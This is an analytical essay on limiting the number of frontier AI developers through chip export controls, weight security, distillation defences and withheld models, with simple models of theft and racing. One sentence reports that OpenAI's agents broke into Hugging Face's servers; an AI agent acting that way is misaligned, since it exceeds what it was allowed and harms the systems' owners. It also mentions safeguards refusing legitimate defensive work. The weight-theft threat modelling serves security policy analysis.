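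Suppliers have gone further than the rule requires. The Financial Times reported that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping servers to the four Southeast Asian countries. Chip distributors have reportedly refused to sell to companies that rent any amount of computing to Chinese businesses. As the deadline approached, one cloud executive complained that nobody knew how to apply for the licence (Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia stops AI GPU shipments to Southeast Asia*).

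The lag formula suggests that being unable to add chips would set Chinese developers back more than losing some of the chips they have. If every Chinese laboratory lost 24 percent of its chips, its lag would grow by about 1.2 months, or 2.7 months if it lost its smuggled chips as well. But a laboratory that can't add any chips while the leader's supply grows fivefold falls behind by another seven months every year, even if its methods keep pace.

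### Delays at Chinese laboratories

Zhipu planned to release GLM-5.5, with roughly 3 trillion parameters, in November but didn't. Tom's Hardware attributed the delay to reduced access to chips. The original Reuters report, published in The Business Times, cited one person familiar with the matter, who said that better safeguards against distillation had partly caused the delay so far and that the new chip rule could push the release into the first quarter of 2027 or later. The Reuters account is more plausible, because the rule had been in force for only about a week.

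Moonshot is more exposed because it rents its training compute and prefers overseas providers. It usually leaves six months between major releases. Kimi K2 came out in July 2025, K2.5 in January 2026 and K3 in July 2026. If it loses overseas access entirely, it expects that gap to grow to 12 months or more, and K4 could slip to mid-2027. A person who knows its operations said capacity inside China couldn't make up the shortfall.

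The same report says that Moonshot switched to distilling from Google's and Meta's models when Claude and GPT outputs became harder to get. Moonshot has attributed K3's gains to its own changes in architecture. If the anonymous accounts are accurate, Moonshot could replace a blocked source of model outputs more easily than a blocked source of chips.

Larger companies have warned of delays too. Tencent's president, Martin Lau, told investors on 18 November that reduced access could lengthen the development of a future Hunyuan model, and said the rule "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's chief executive said the company might scale back its long-term data-centre target, according to The Straits Times. These warnings are credible because companies rarely volunteer bad news on earnings calls, but they are forecasts, and the models that the rule has slowed will mostly appear in 2027.

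### Domestic chips and other ways around

DeepSeek is reportedly training its next flagship model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend chips. People familiar with the work told Hindustan Times that success would indicate that Chinese chips can handle frontier-scale training. But in 2025 DeepSeek delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, has claimed that DeepSeek, Moonshot, MiniMax and Ant Group developed their latest models on Blackwell chips, which the US bars from export to China.

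Individual Huawei chips remain far behind Nvidia's. Tom's Hardware reports that the coming Ascend 950DT will reach 2 petaflops (2 quadrillion calculations a second) in low-precision arithmetic, against 35 to 50 for Nvidia's Rubin. If both figures use the same precision, one Rubin chip is about 18 to 25 times as fast at this arithmetic. Rubin has only about five times the memory bandwidth, so its advantage is probably smaller on some tasks. Huawei compensates by linking hundreds of thousands of chips, all of which it must first manufacture.

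Developers can also try to reduce the compute they need. In late November Zhipu released GLM-5.4, built on an existing model with 750 billion parameters, and claimed that a new design lets it match models with 2 to 3 trillion parameters. That would be a large gain, but it is Zhipu's own claim.

The rule also has gaps. Chinese companies can still lease data centres in the United States, and analysts have found drafting errors in the text, according to The Straits Times' *New US AI and data centre curbs threaten South-east Asia’s tech ambitions*. The rule exempts chips for social media and some other commercial purposes (Mint's *A game-changing move just gave America the edge over China in AI*). Moonshot is looking for capacity in Europe, where the licence requirement also applies, and other companies are exploring leases through local entities with no obvious ties to China. The rule's effect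 will depend heavily on enforcement. In the longer run, the restrictions could strengthen Huawei by giving it customers who would have preferred Nvidia.

### How chip limits restrain distillation

Anthropic argues that chip limits also restrain distillation, but they restrain some parts of the work more than others. DeepSeek trained V3, which has 671 billion parameters, on 14.8 trillion tokens. At V3's compute per token, one pass over the 755 billion tokens that Alibaba's campaign might have collected would take about 143,000 chip-hours, or eight days on 750 H100s, which a laboratory could do without crossing the new threshold.

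Training the student's base model takes far more compute than the distillation pass. If compute grows in proportion to model size, training a model with 3 trillion parameters on the same 14.8 trillion tokens would take about 12.5 million chip-hours, or nearly two years on 750 H100s. The distillation pass would take about five weeks. Reinforcement learning would add to that.

A former Alibaba engineer told Reuters that distillation is attractive because a team can get repeated use from one expensive query by keeping the useful answers and training its own system on them (The Straits Times). Distillation saves the most compute for a laboratory that already has a good base model or can download one. Zhipu reused existing models for GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4, but to train a new base model the size of GLM-5.5, it needs a large cluster for months.

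## How far weight security limits the number of frontier actors

A laboratory without the chips to train a large base model could steal one instead. Weight security prevents this, but it reduces the number of frontier actors only if the laboratory has no other way to reach the frontier. The same applies to holders, which only need to be able to run a frontier-level model.

Past cases reveal little about how far weight security limits the number of frontier actors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND's count of one or two leaks is consistent with this, because the leakers already had permission to use the files. As far as is publicly known, every organisation now near the frontier got there by routes other than weight theft.

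### A comparison of times

Suppose an actor could have a frontier-level model T_theft months from now by stealing one, or T_other months from now by the fastest of its other routes. If H is the period that matters, weight security keeps the actor out when:

T_theft ≤ H < T_other

If T_theft is three months and T_other is 15 months, perfect weight security keeps the actor out for all of a one-year period. Over a three-year period, it delays the actor by only 12 months. If T_other is shorter than T_theft, weight security makes no difference.

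The right time horizon H depends on the danger. Software companies that want to fix flaws before attackers find them may need only a few months, while a government that fears new biological weapons may care about the next decade.

Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, applies similar reasoning to the decision to release a model. Withholding it, he argues, delays only the actors that lack another way to get something comparable. He assumes that each route has a constant chance of success per unit of time, so the rates of independent routes add up. If theft succeeds at a rate of a per year and the other routes at a combined rate of b, blocking theft lowers the chance that the actor has a frontier-level model after t years by:

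reduction = e^(−b × t) − e^(−(a + b) × t)

The table below sets a at 0.5 for two imaginary actors. The other routes take the well-equipped actor one year on average (b = 1) and the poorly equipped actor ten years (b = 0.1).

| Period | Reduction for the well-equipped actor (percentage points) | Reduction for the poorly equipped actor (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Six months | 13 | 21 |
| One year | 14 | 36 |
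| Three years | 4 | 58 |

The effect of weight security on the well-equipped actor peaks after about ten months and then fades, because that actor reaches frontier capability anyway. The effect on the poorly equipped actor keeps growing for more than three years.

Commey assumes that actors succeed independently, which leaves out the case where a thief posts the weights online and everyone with enough chips gets them on the same day. Preventing one such theft could keep dozens of organisations from obtaining the weights.

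### What it takes to run a stolen model

Running a model takes far fewer chips than training one. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 32 of them, or four standard servers, can hold a two-terabyte model with room to spare. At $2 per chip-hour, the 32 chips cost about $560,000 a year. RAND assumes that a crime syndicate can spend up to $1 million on a single hacking operation, so a well-organised one could probably afford the servers. It would also need engineers who could work out the model's architecture and rebuild the software that runs it, which the developer may have written for different chips.

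Such a gang would have the same model as the developer but could do much less with it. A gigawatt data centre with 700,000 H100s could hold about 22,000 copies, while the gang could hold one. A single copy might be enough to find a flaw in a bank's software, but a government that wanted to run thousands of automated researchers would need thousands of times as many chips.

A stolen model also goes out of date. Under the six-month cut-off, it stops counting as frontier-level six months after it was the best available, so delaying a theft by that long is as good as preventing it. If a developer capped outgoing traffic at one megabit per second, a two-terabyte file would take about 185 days to leave. *Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) also defines weight security levels by time. To reach a given level, a developer must have a 95 percent chance of stopping the matching class of attacker from stealing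 the weights in under two months. But a model that can help someone build a weapon is still dangerous after six months, so delay is less useful against that kind of harm.

Some actors get the weights with the developer's consent. *Classified Frontier* (2026), a post on a personal blog, describes couriers carrying the weights of OpenAI's o3 to Venado, a supercomputer on a classified US government network. Venado's operators could then run a model they hadn't trained.

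### Four actors, counted two ways

The times in the next two tables are illustrative assumptions, informed by the cases in earlier sections, and don't describe any real organisation.

The company has a cluster as large as the leaders' but a weak model, much as Meta did in 2025. The laboratory has strong researchers but too few chips to stay within six months of the best model. The state has plenty of money but no AI laboratory, and the criminal group can pay for a few servers. If theft is possible, each actor gets the best model's weights in month three and can steal every successor.

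| Actor | Months until it holds a frontier-level model, theft possible | Theft blocked | Months until it can train one, theft possible | Theft blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company with a frontier-scale cluster | 3 | 9 | 8 | 9 |
| Capable laboratory short of chips | 3 | 18 | 6 | 18 |
| State with money but no laboratory | 6 | 30 | 27 | 30 |
| Criminal group | 6 | Never | Never | Never |

The company's nine months match the time between Meta's main hiring and its release of Muse Spark. Stealing a model might save the company a month, because the stolen model could write training material for the new one.

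The laboratory gains much more. Without theft, it has to wait an assumed 18 months (see table) until it has about a quarter of the leader's chips. If it steals a base model, it only has to do the post-training. Zhipu took two months to get from GLM-5.2 to GLM-5.3 on the same base, so three months is a reasonable guess for the post-training. The laboratory would then be training frontier models, but only for as long as it could keep stealing new bases.

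The state's 30 months is slightly longer than the 26 Anthropic took, because recent spinouts have found the frontier harder to reach. Stolen weights would give the state a model to study and copy, but it would still have to recruit a team and build a cluster. The state and the criminal group also need three months after the theft to get the model running.

Counting the actors that have reached each stage gives these totals:

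| Months from now | Holders, theft possible | Holders, theft blocked | Frontier actors, theft possible | Frontier actors, theft blocked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 12 | 4 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 24 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 36 | 4 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Blocking theft removes all four holders at six months and still removes one after three years. It removes one frontier actor, the laboratory short of chips, in the first year and none by the second year.

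The number of actors with a frontier-level model depends on whether the attackers steal repeatedly. If they succeed only once, the stolen model stops counting as frontier-level in month nine. By month 12, the state and the criminal group no longer have a frontier-level model, and only the company and perhaps the laboratory do.

The number of holders also depends on how far open-weight models trail the frontier. If the best one trails by four months, the state and the criminal group can download it and become holders without stealing anything. If it trails by eight months, it falls outside the six-month cut-off and downloading it doesn't make them holders. Published estimates run from four to eight months, so it is unclear whether weight security at the leading companies removes any holders. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*,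 Moonshot concedes that its open-weight Kimi K3 trails the top models from Anthropic and OpenAI. But anyone with suitable hardware can run it and remove its safeguards.

Weight security still protects the best closed model's lead over the best open one. That lead matters most just after a closed model gains a dangerous new ability. GLM-5.3 could build complete cyberattacks about four months after Mythos Preview could, so keeping Mythos Preview's weights safe gave defenders that much time against criminals who could only download models.

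### The argument that theft would change a great deal

RAND's researchers argue for protecting weights because a thief can skip the computing, data and research needed to train the model. In a later study, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues write that the weights give an adversary "immediate, deployable capability". This is a strong argument that weight security limits who can hold a frontier model, especially among actors that could never train one, but it does little to show whether a thief could go on to build the next model.

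In the "Lock Down the Labs" chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner conceded that stealing GPT-4's weights wouldn't do much for China. He worried about the theft of a later model that could do AI research by itself, because a country that stole it could run many copies to automate its own research, even if it had previously been far behind. He also warned that Russia, Iran and North Korea could steal the most powerful models.

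If Aschenbrenner is right, a holder of the weights becomes a frontier actor if it has enough chips. The number of chips matters because automated researchers still have to test their ideas. The lag formula in the previous section puts a rival with a tenth of the leader's chips ten months behind, even with identical methods. According to Hindustan Times, America's technology giants each have more advanced chips than all their Chinese competitors combined. Aschenbrenner responds that China may be able to build power plants and data centres faster than the United States. China could then use a stolen automated researcher, but Iran or North Korea would still lack the chips.

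Dean's forecast is part of *AI 2027*, a scenario of rapid AI progress published in 2025. In it, China trails the best American models by about six months until early 2027, when it steals the weights of the most advanced one. The American developer then tightens its security with government help, but it needs about another year to protect against the strongest state operations.

Dean's assumed six-month lag has held up well against later measurements. He also expected China to begin merging its AI companies into one national project around mid-2026, but DeepSeek, Zhipu and Moonshot were still developing separate models in November. A Chinese project six months behind is already a borderline frontier actor, so the theft in his scenario changes the gap between the first two actors much more than it changes the number of frontier actors.

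### The argument that it would change little

Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, uses the term "security doomers" for people who think that developers can't protect AI systems from determined states, or that doing so would slow research too much to be worthwhile. In *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*, he sets out their reasons before answering them. They argue that DeepSeek seemed to match o1 cheaply, that rivals can distil a model without access to its weights, and that staff who change companies take secrets with them. On this view, expensive weight security blocks only one of many routes to the same capability.

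Aschenbrenner's essay partly supports the doomers. He thought algorithmic secrets needed protection years before weights did, and that stealing them would be worth at least as much to China as a cluster ten times larger. He also quoted the investor Marc Andreessen, who assumed in 2024 that China was already downloading all of the American labs' research and code every night. If Andreessen was right, Chinese models ought to have caught up by now. They still trail, which suggests either that he was wrong or that research and code are not enough without chips.

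Aschenbrenner's forecast that leaked secrets would be China's most likely way to stay competitive is also open to question. Chinese laboratories have stayed fairly close to the frontier, but the public evidence points mainly to distillation, published research and their own work as the reasons. DeepSeek had published the learning method behind R1 four months before his essay appeared.

Dean also considers secrets much harder to guard than weights. An attacker needs to take only about a kilobyte a month to get what Dean defines as the most useful secrets, compared with two terabytes for the weights. He describes this as a factor of about a million, but his figures imply a factor of two billion. He estimates that about 1,000 employees at the leading American company had broad access to the secrets in 2024.

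Brundage accepts that protecting most secrets would cost too much, but argues that secrets are useful mainly because they help a company make better weights or use its weights more effectively, so it still matters who has the most capable weights. He thinks people overstate the effect of distillation, because R1 remained weaker than OpenAI's best models even if it learned from them. A distilled copy may also be a poor substitute when the attacker needs the original base model. He agrees with RAND that few staff need direct access to the whole weight file.

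His reply is convincing about holders, but it doesn't show that weight security keeps a well-equipped company from training its own frontier model, and he doesn't claim that it does. He estimated that no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor in 2025. This suggests that weight security doesn't stop such companies, because they had caught up with one another without any known theft of weights.

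Commey adds that restrictions can delay people who would use a model for defence. A state can try to steal or distil a withheld model, but a volunteer who maintains security software usually can't. Hugging Face had a similar problem after OpenAI's agents broke into its servers in July 2026. According to CBS News, the company used open-weight models to help investigate because the safeguards on closed models had misclassified its analysis as an attack. This is a drawback of restricting models in general, not of weight security in particular, since stolen weights would rarely reach defenders first.

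### Whether blocked thieves take other routes

A laboratory that can't steal weights may put more effort into distillation, hiring or stealing methods. Suppose the rate of success per year is 0.3 for theft of weights, 0.5 for distillation, 0.3 for hiring and leaked methods together, and 0.4 for the laboratory's own research. Adding the rates, as Commey does, gives the average wait for a frontier-level model:

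average wait in months = 12 / (sum of the rates of the open routes)

| Routes that the defenders close | Average wait (months) |
|---|---|
| None | 8 |
| Theft of weights | 10 |
| Distillation | 12 |
| Theft of weights and distillation | 17 |
| Everything except the laboratory's own research | 30 |

Blocking theft alone delays the laboratory by two months, but blocking it when distillation is already blocked adds five. Each blocked route makes blocking the next one more valuable, which is a reason to block several together. If the laboratory shifts its effort to the remaining routes and they speed up by 0.1 in total, blocking theft alone adds only about 1.2 months.

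No blocked attempt at weight theft is on record, so nobody has seen how a rival responds to one. The rival would most likely steal methods instead, because the same people can do it with mostly the same techniques. Most of the basic measures for protecting methods are already part of weight security, so a laboratory that guards its weights also gives its methods some protection. Traffic limits are one of the best defences for weights, but they do not stop the theft of a training recipe of a few kilobytes.

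Distillers offer better evidence of substitution. As described earlier, Zhipu and Moonshot turned to other teacher models when American companies tightened their defences, and SenseTime bought saved conversations. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) cites a South China Morning Post claim that Thinking Machines generated early training data for its Inkling model partly with Moonshot's Kimi K2.5. If so, an American spinout combined its founders' experience with a Chinese open-weight teacher, and better weight security at American companies would have affected neither.

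Closing several routes is expensive. Hindustan Times reports that Anthropic's measures against distillation might cost it 5 to 7 percent of its revenue. That would be $0.8 billion to $1.1 billion of the $16.3 billion it earned in the first half of 2026. Protecting methods at the highest levels would also slow research.

Chip limits avoid part of this problem because every route to training a frontier model needs chips. Commey notes that when several requirements must all be met, the slowest one determines how long the whole process takes. A laboratory that lacks only chips therefore gains nothing from more data or better methods until it gets the chips. But a stolen model can run on 32 chips, far below the roughly 750 at which the American rule of November 2026 takes effect. Export controls mainly limit the number of frontier actors and weight security mainly limits the number of holders,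 so neither is a good substitute for the other.

### Models that outsiders can't query

In 2026 American developers began to withhold more of their strongest models from the public. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to selected organisations and keeps Model 2 internal. Axios reported that OpenAI limited GPT-6 Astra's full cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Reuters reported that in September OpenAI shelved the planned public release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal safety tests.

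Distillers can learn only from models they can query. In the simple model of distillation used earlier, a rival's lag settles at d + (1 − s) / c, where d is the delay that copying can't remove, and s and c measure the rival's own research and its copying. If the leader keeps each new model to itself for w months, this becomes:

lag = d + w + (1 − s) / c

The self-reliant rival in the earlier example trailed by four months. If the leader delays each release by two months, that rival's lag rises to six months, and a four-month delay raises it to eight. A thief who can get into the leader's network doesn't have to wait for a release. Withholding models therefore makes stealing the weights more attractive relative to distillation, and weight security more important.

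The size of this effect depends on how long companies hold models back. Independent testers had scored GPT-6.2 Astra by November, so shelving its predecessor probably delayed distillers by only a month or two. A company may also release a model publicly but withhold one skill, such as cyberattack.

Project Glasswing, which gave a small group of large American firms access to Anthropic's restricted model, provides some evidence of how useful such a model is. *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026) compares those firms with Chinese and Russian firms, which Anthropic's terms excluded. The firms with access roughly doubled the number of hidden flaws they removed from their software, relative to the excluded firms. The study found no evidence that attackers exploited the additional flaws. The comparison depends on the assumption that the two groups would otherwise have changed in the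 same way, but it suggests that an attacker with the stolen weights could find many flaws that software companies hadn't yet fixed.

Restricted releases are meant to give defenders time, and theft can cut that time short. Commey's condition is that the selected defenders have to finish protecting their systems before adversaries get a comparable model and before the developer releases the model to everyone. If defenders finish at a rate of m per year, adversaries succeed at a rate of r, and the restricted period lasts t years, the chance that the defenders finish first is:

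chance = m / (m + r) × (1 − e^(−(m + r) × t))

Suppose that defenders take four months on average (m = 3 per year), adversaries take about 13 months by routes other than theft (r = 0.95 per year), and the restricted period lasts six months. The defenders then finish first 65 percent of the time. If theft of the weights adds 1 per year to the adversaries' rate, the chance falls to 56 percent. Better weight security helps here, but doubling the defenders' repair speed would help more, raising the 56 percent to about 74 even with theft still possible.

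Withheld models may be easier to guard than public ones. A developer that serves a model to millions of people has to put copies of the weights in many data centres, some run by other companies, while an internal model can stay in one or two places. But a limited release still creates openings, such as the access key that contractors used to reach Mythos Preview in April.

### When research know-how moves into machines

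Hiring and spinouts work because researchers carry know-how in their heads. If AI systems do more of the research, fewer people will know all the important methods. Dean forecasts that about 2,000 employees at the leading American company will have access to its most valuable recent secrets through 2026. He expects the number to fall to 200 in 2027, and about 100 by the end of that year, as AI takes over research and the company splits its staff into smaller groups.

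This would make espionage through staff harder, but not by as much as one might expect. If each employee has a 1 percent chance of working for a foreign service, which is the peak rate Dean assumes, the chance of at least one informant among n employees is:

chance = 1 − 0.99^n

A group of 2,000 would contain about 20 informants on average. The chance of at least one informant is 87 percent in a group of 200 and 63 percent in a group of 100. Dean thinks the last informant would lose access when the group shrinks to 100. Based on these numbers, that is possible but unlikely unless the company also improves its screening.

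Rivals would gain less by hiring people who supervised AI agents doing research, because those recruits may know what the agents found but not how. Founders who leave to start a company would take less know-how with them for the same reason. But they may also need less, because AI agents, like those at Jeff Dean's Discovery Loop, can do work that once took an experienced engineer. How spinouts fare will depend on whether they can rent agents as good as the ones their founders left behind.

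Know-how in a computer system is also easier to restrict than know-how in a person's memory. A company can record who reads an experiment log and revoke access, but it can't make a former employee forget. However, someone who breaks into the system may be able to copy years of logs at once, more than any recruit could remember.

The biggest change would be in the value of the weights. Today a stolen model helps only a little in building its successor, but a model that could do most of a laboratory's research would also give the thief something like a research staff. A thief with a large cluster could then reasonably be counted as a frontier actor, as Aschenbrenner feared, and weight security would limit both the number of actors that have frontier models and the number that can build them.

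A thief might still lack the infrastructure that self-improving AI needs, a problem some Chinese researchers fear distillers will face. A stolen automated researcher could help build it, but that would take time and chips. So the four-actor table would change most for the company and the laboratory, somewhat for the state, and hardly at all for the criminal group. The state already has money for chips, so a stolen automated researcher could cut its 27 months substantially, perhaps to the time it takes to build a data centre.

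### What the counts leave out about racing

Having fewer frontier actors may make an AI race less dangerous. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) cites a 2016 model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman in which each team decides how much safety to give up for speed. Adding teams to the model makes a disaster more likely, but the risk also depends on how close the teams are in skill. A team with a large lead can be careful, while nearly equal teams have more to gain by giving up safety for speed. The paper also warns that officials might accept a double-digit risk of losing control of AI if falling behind a rival seemed worse.

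Aschenbrenner similarly argues that a lead of one to two years gives a country reasonable time to make a powerful system safe, while a lead of one to two months gives it almost none. By this reasoning, weight security reduces the pressure to race, because theft is the quickest way for a distant rival to narrow the gap.

*Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that better security gives both sides more reason to hurry, because it makes winning more valuable and losing worse. If rivals can steal the winner's model, winning brings only a brief advantage and losing isn't so bad. In *Peter Jordan's quick takes*, Jordan imagines the extreme case, in which theft is impossible and whoever builds human-level AI first could dominate everyone else. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) likewise argues that cyberattacks, or the threat of them,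 make it harder for anyone to gain a big lead.

The other routes limit this effect too. If rivals could catch up with the winner in six months without theft and in two months with it, perfect weight security would extend the winner's lead by four months, which is far from permanent dominance. The extra time would matter much more if automated research let the winner pull further ahead during it. The argument also leaves out that security can help a leader that wants to slow down. A developer that spends three months on safety tests is more likely to keep its lead if its weights are secure.

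The number of frontier actors is a poor guide to how much pressure a leader faces to shorten testing. A leader with one rival a month behind has less time for testing than a leader with four rivals five months behind. Weight security can stop a laboratory that is eight months behind from catching up immediately by stealing weights, but it can't widen the gaps between the five American companies at or near the top, which got there without any known theft.
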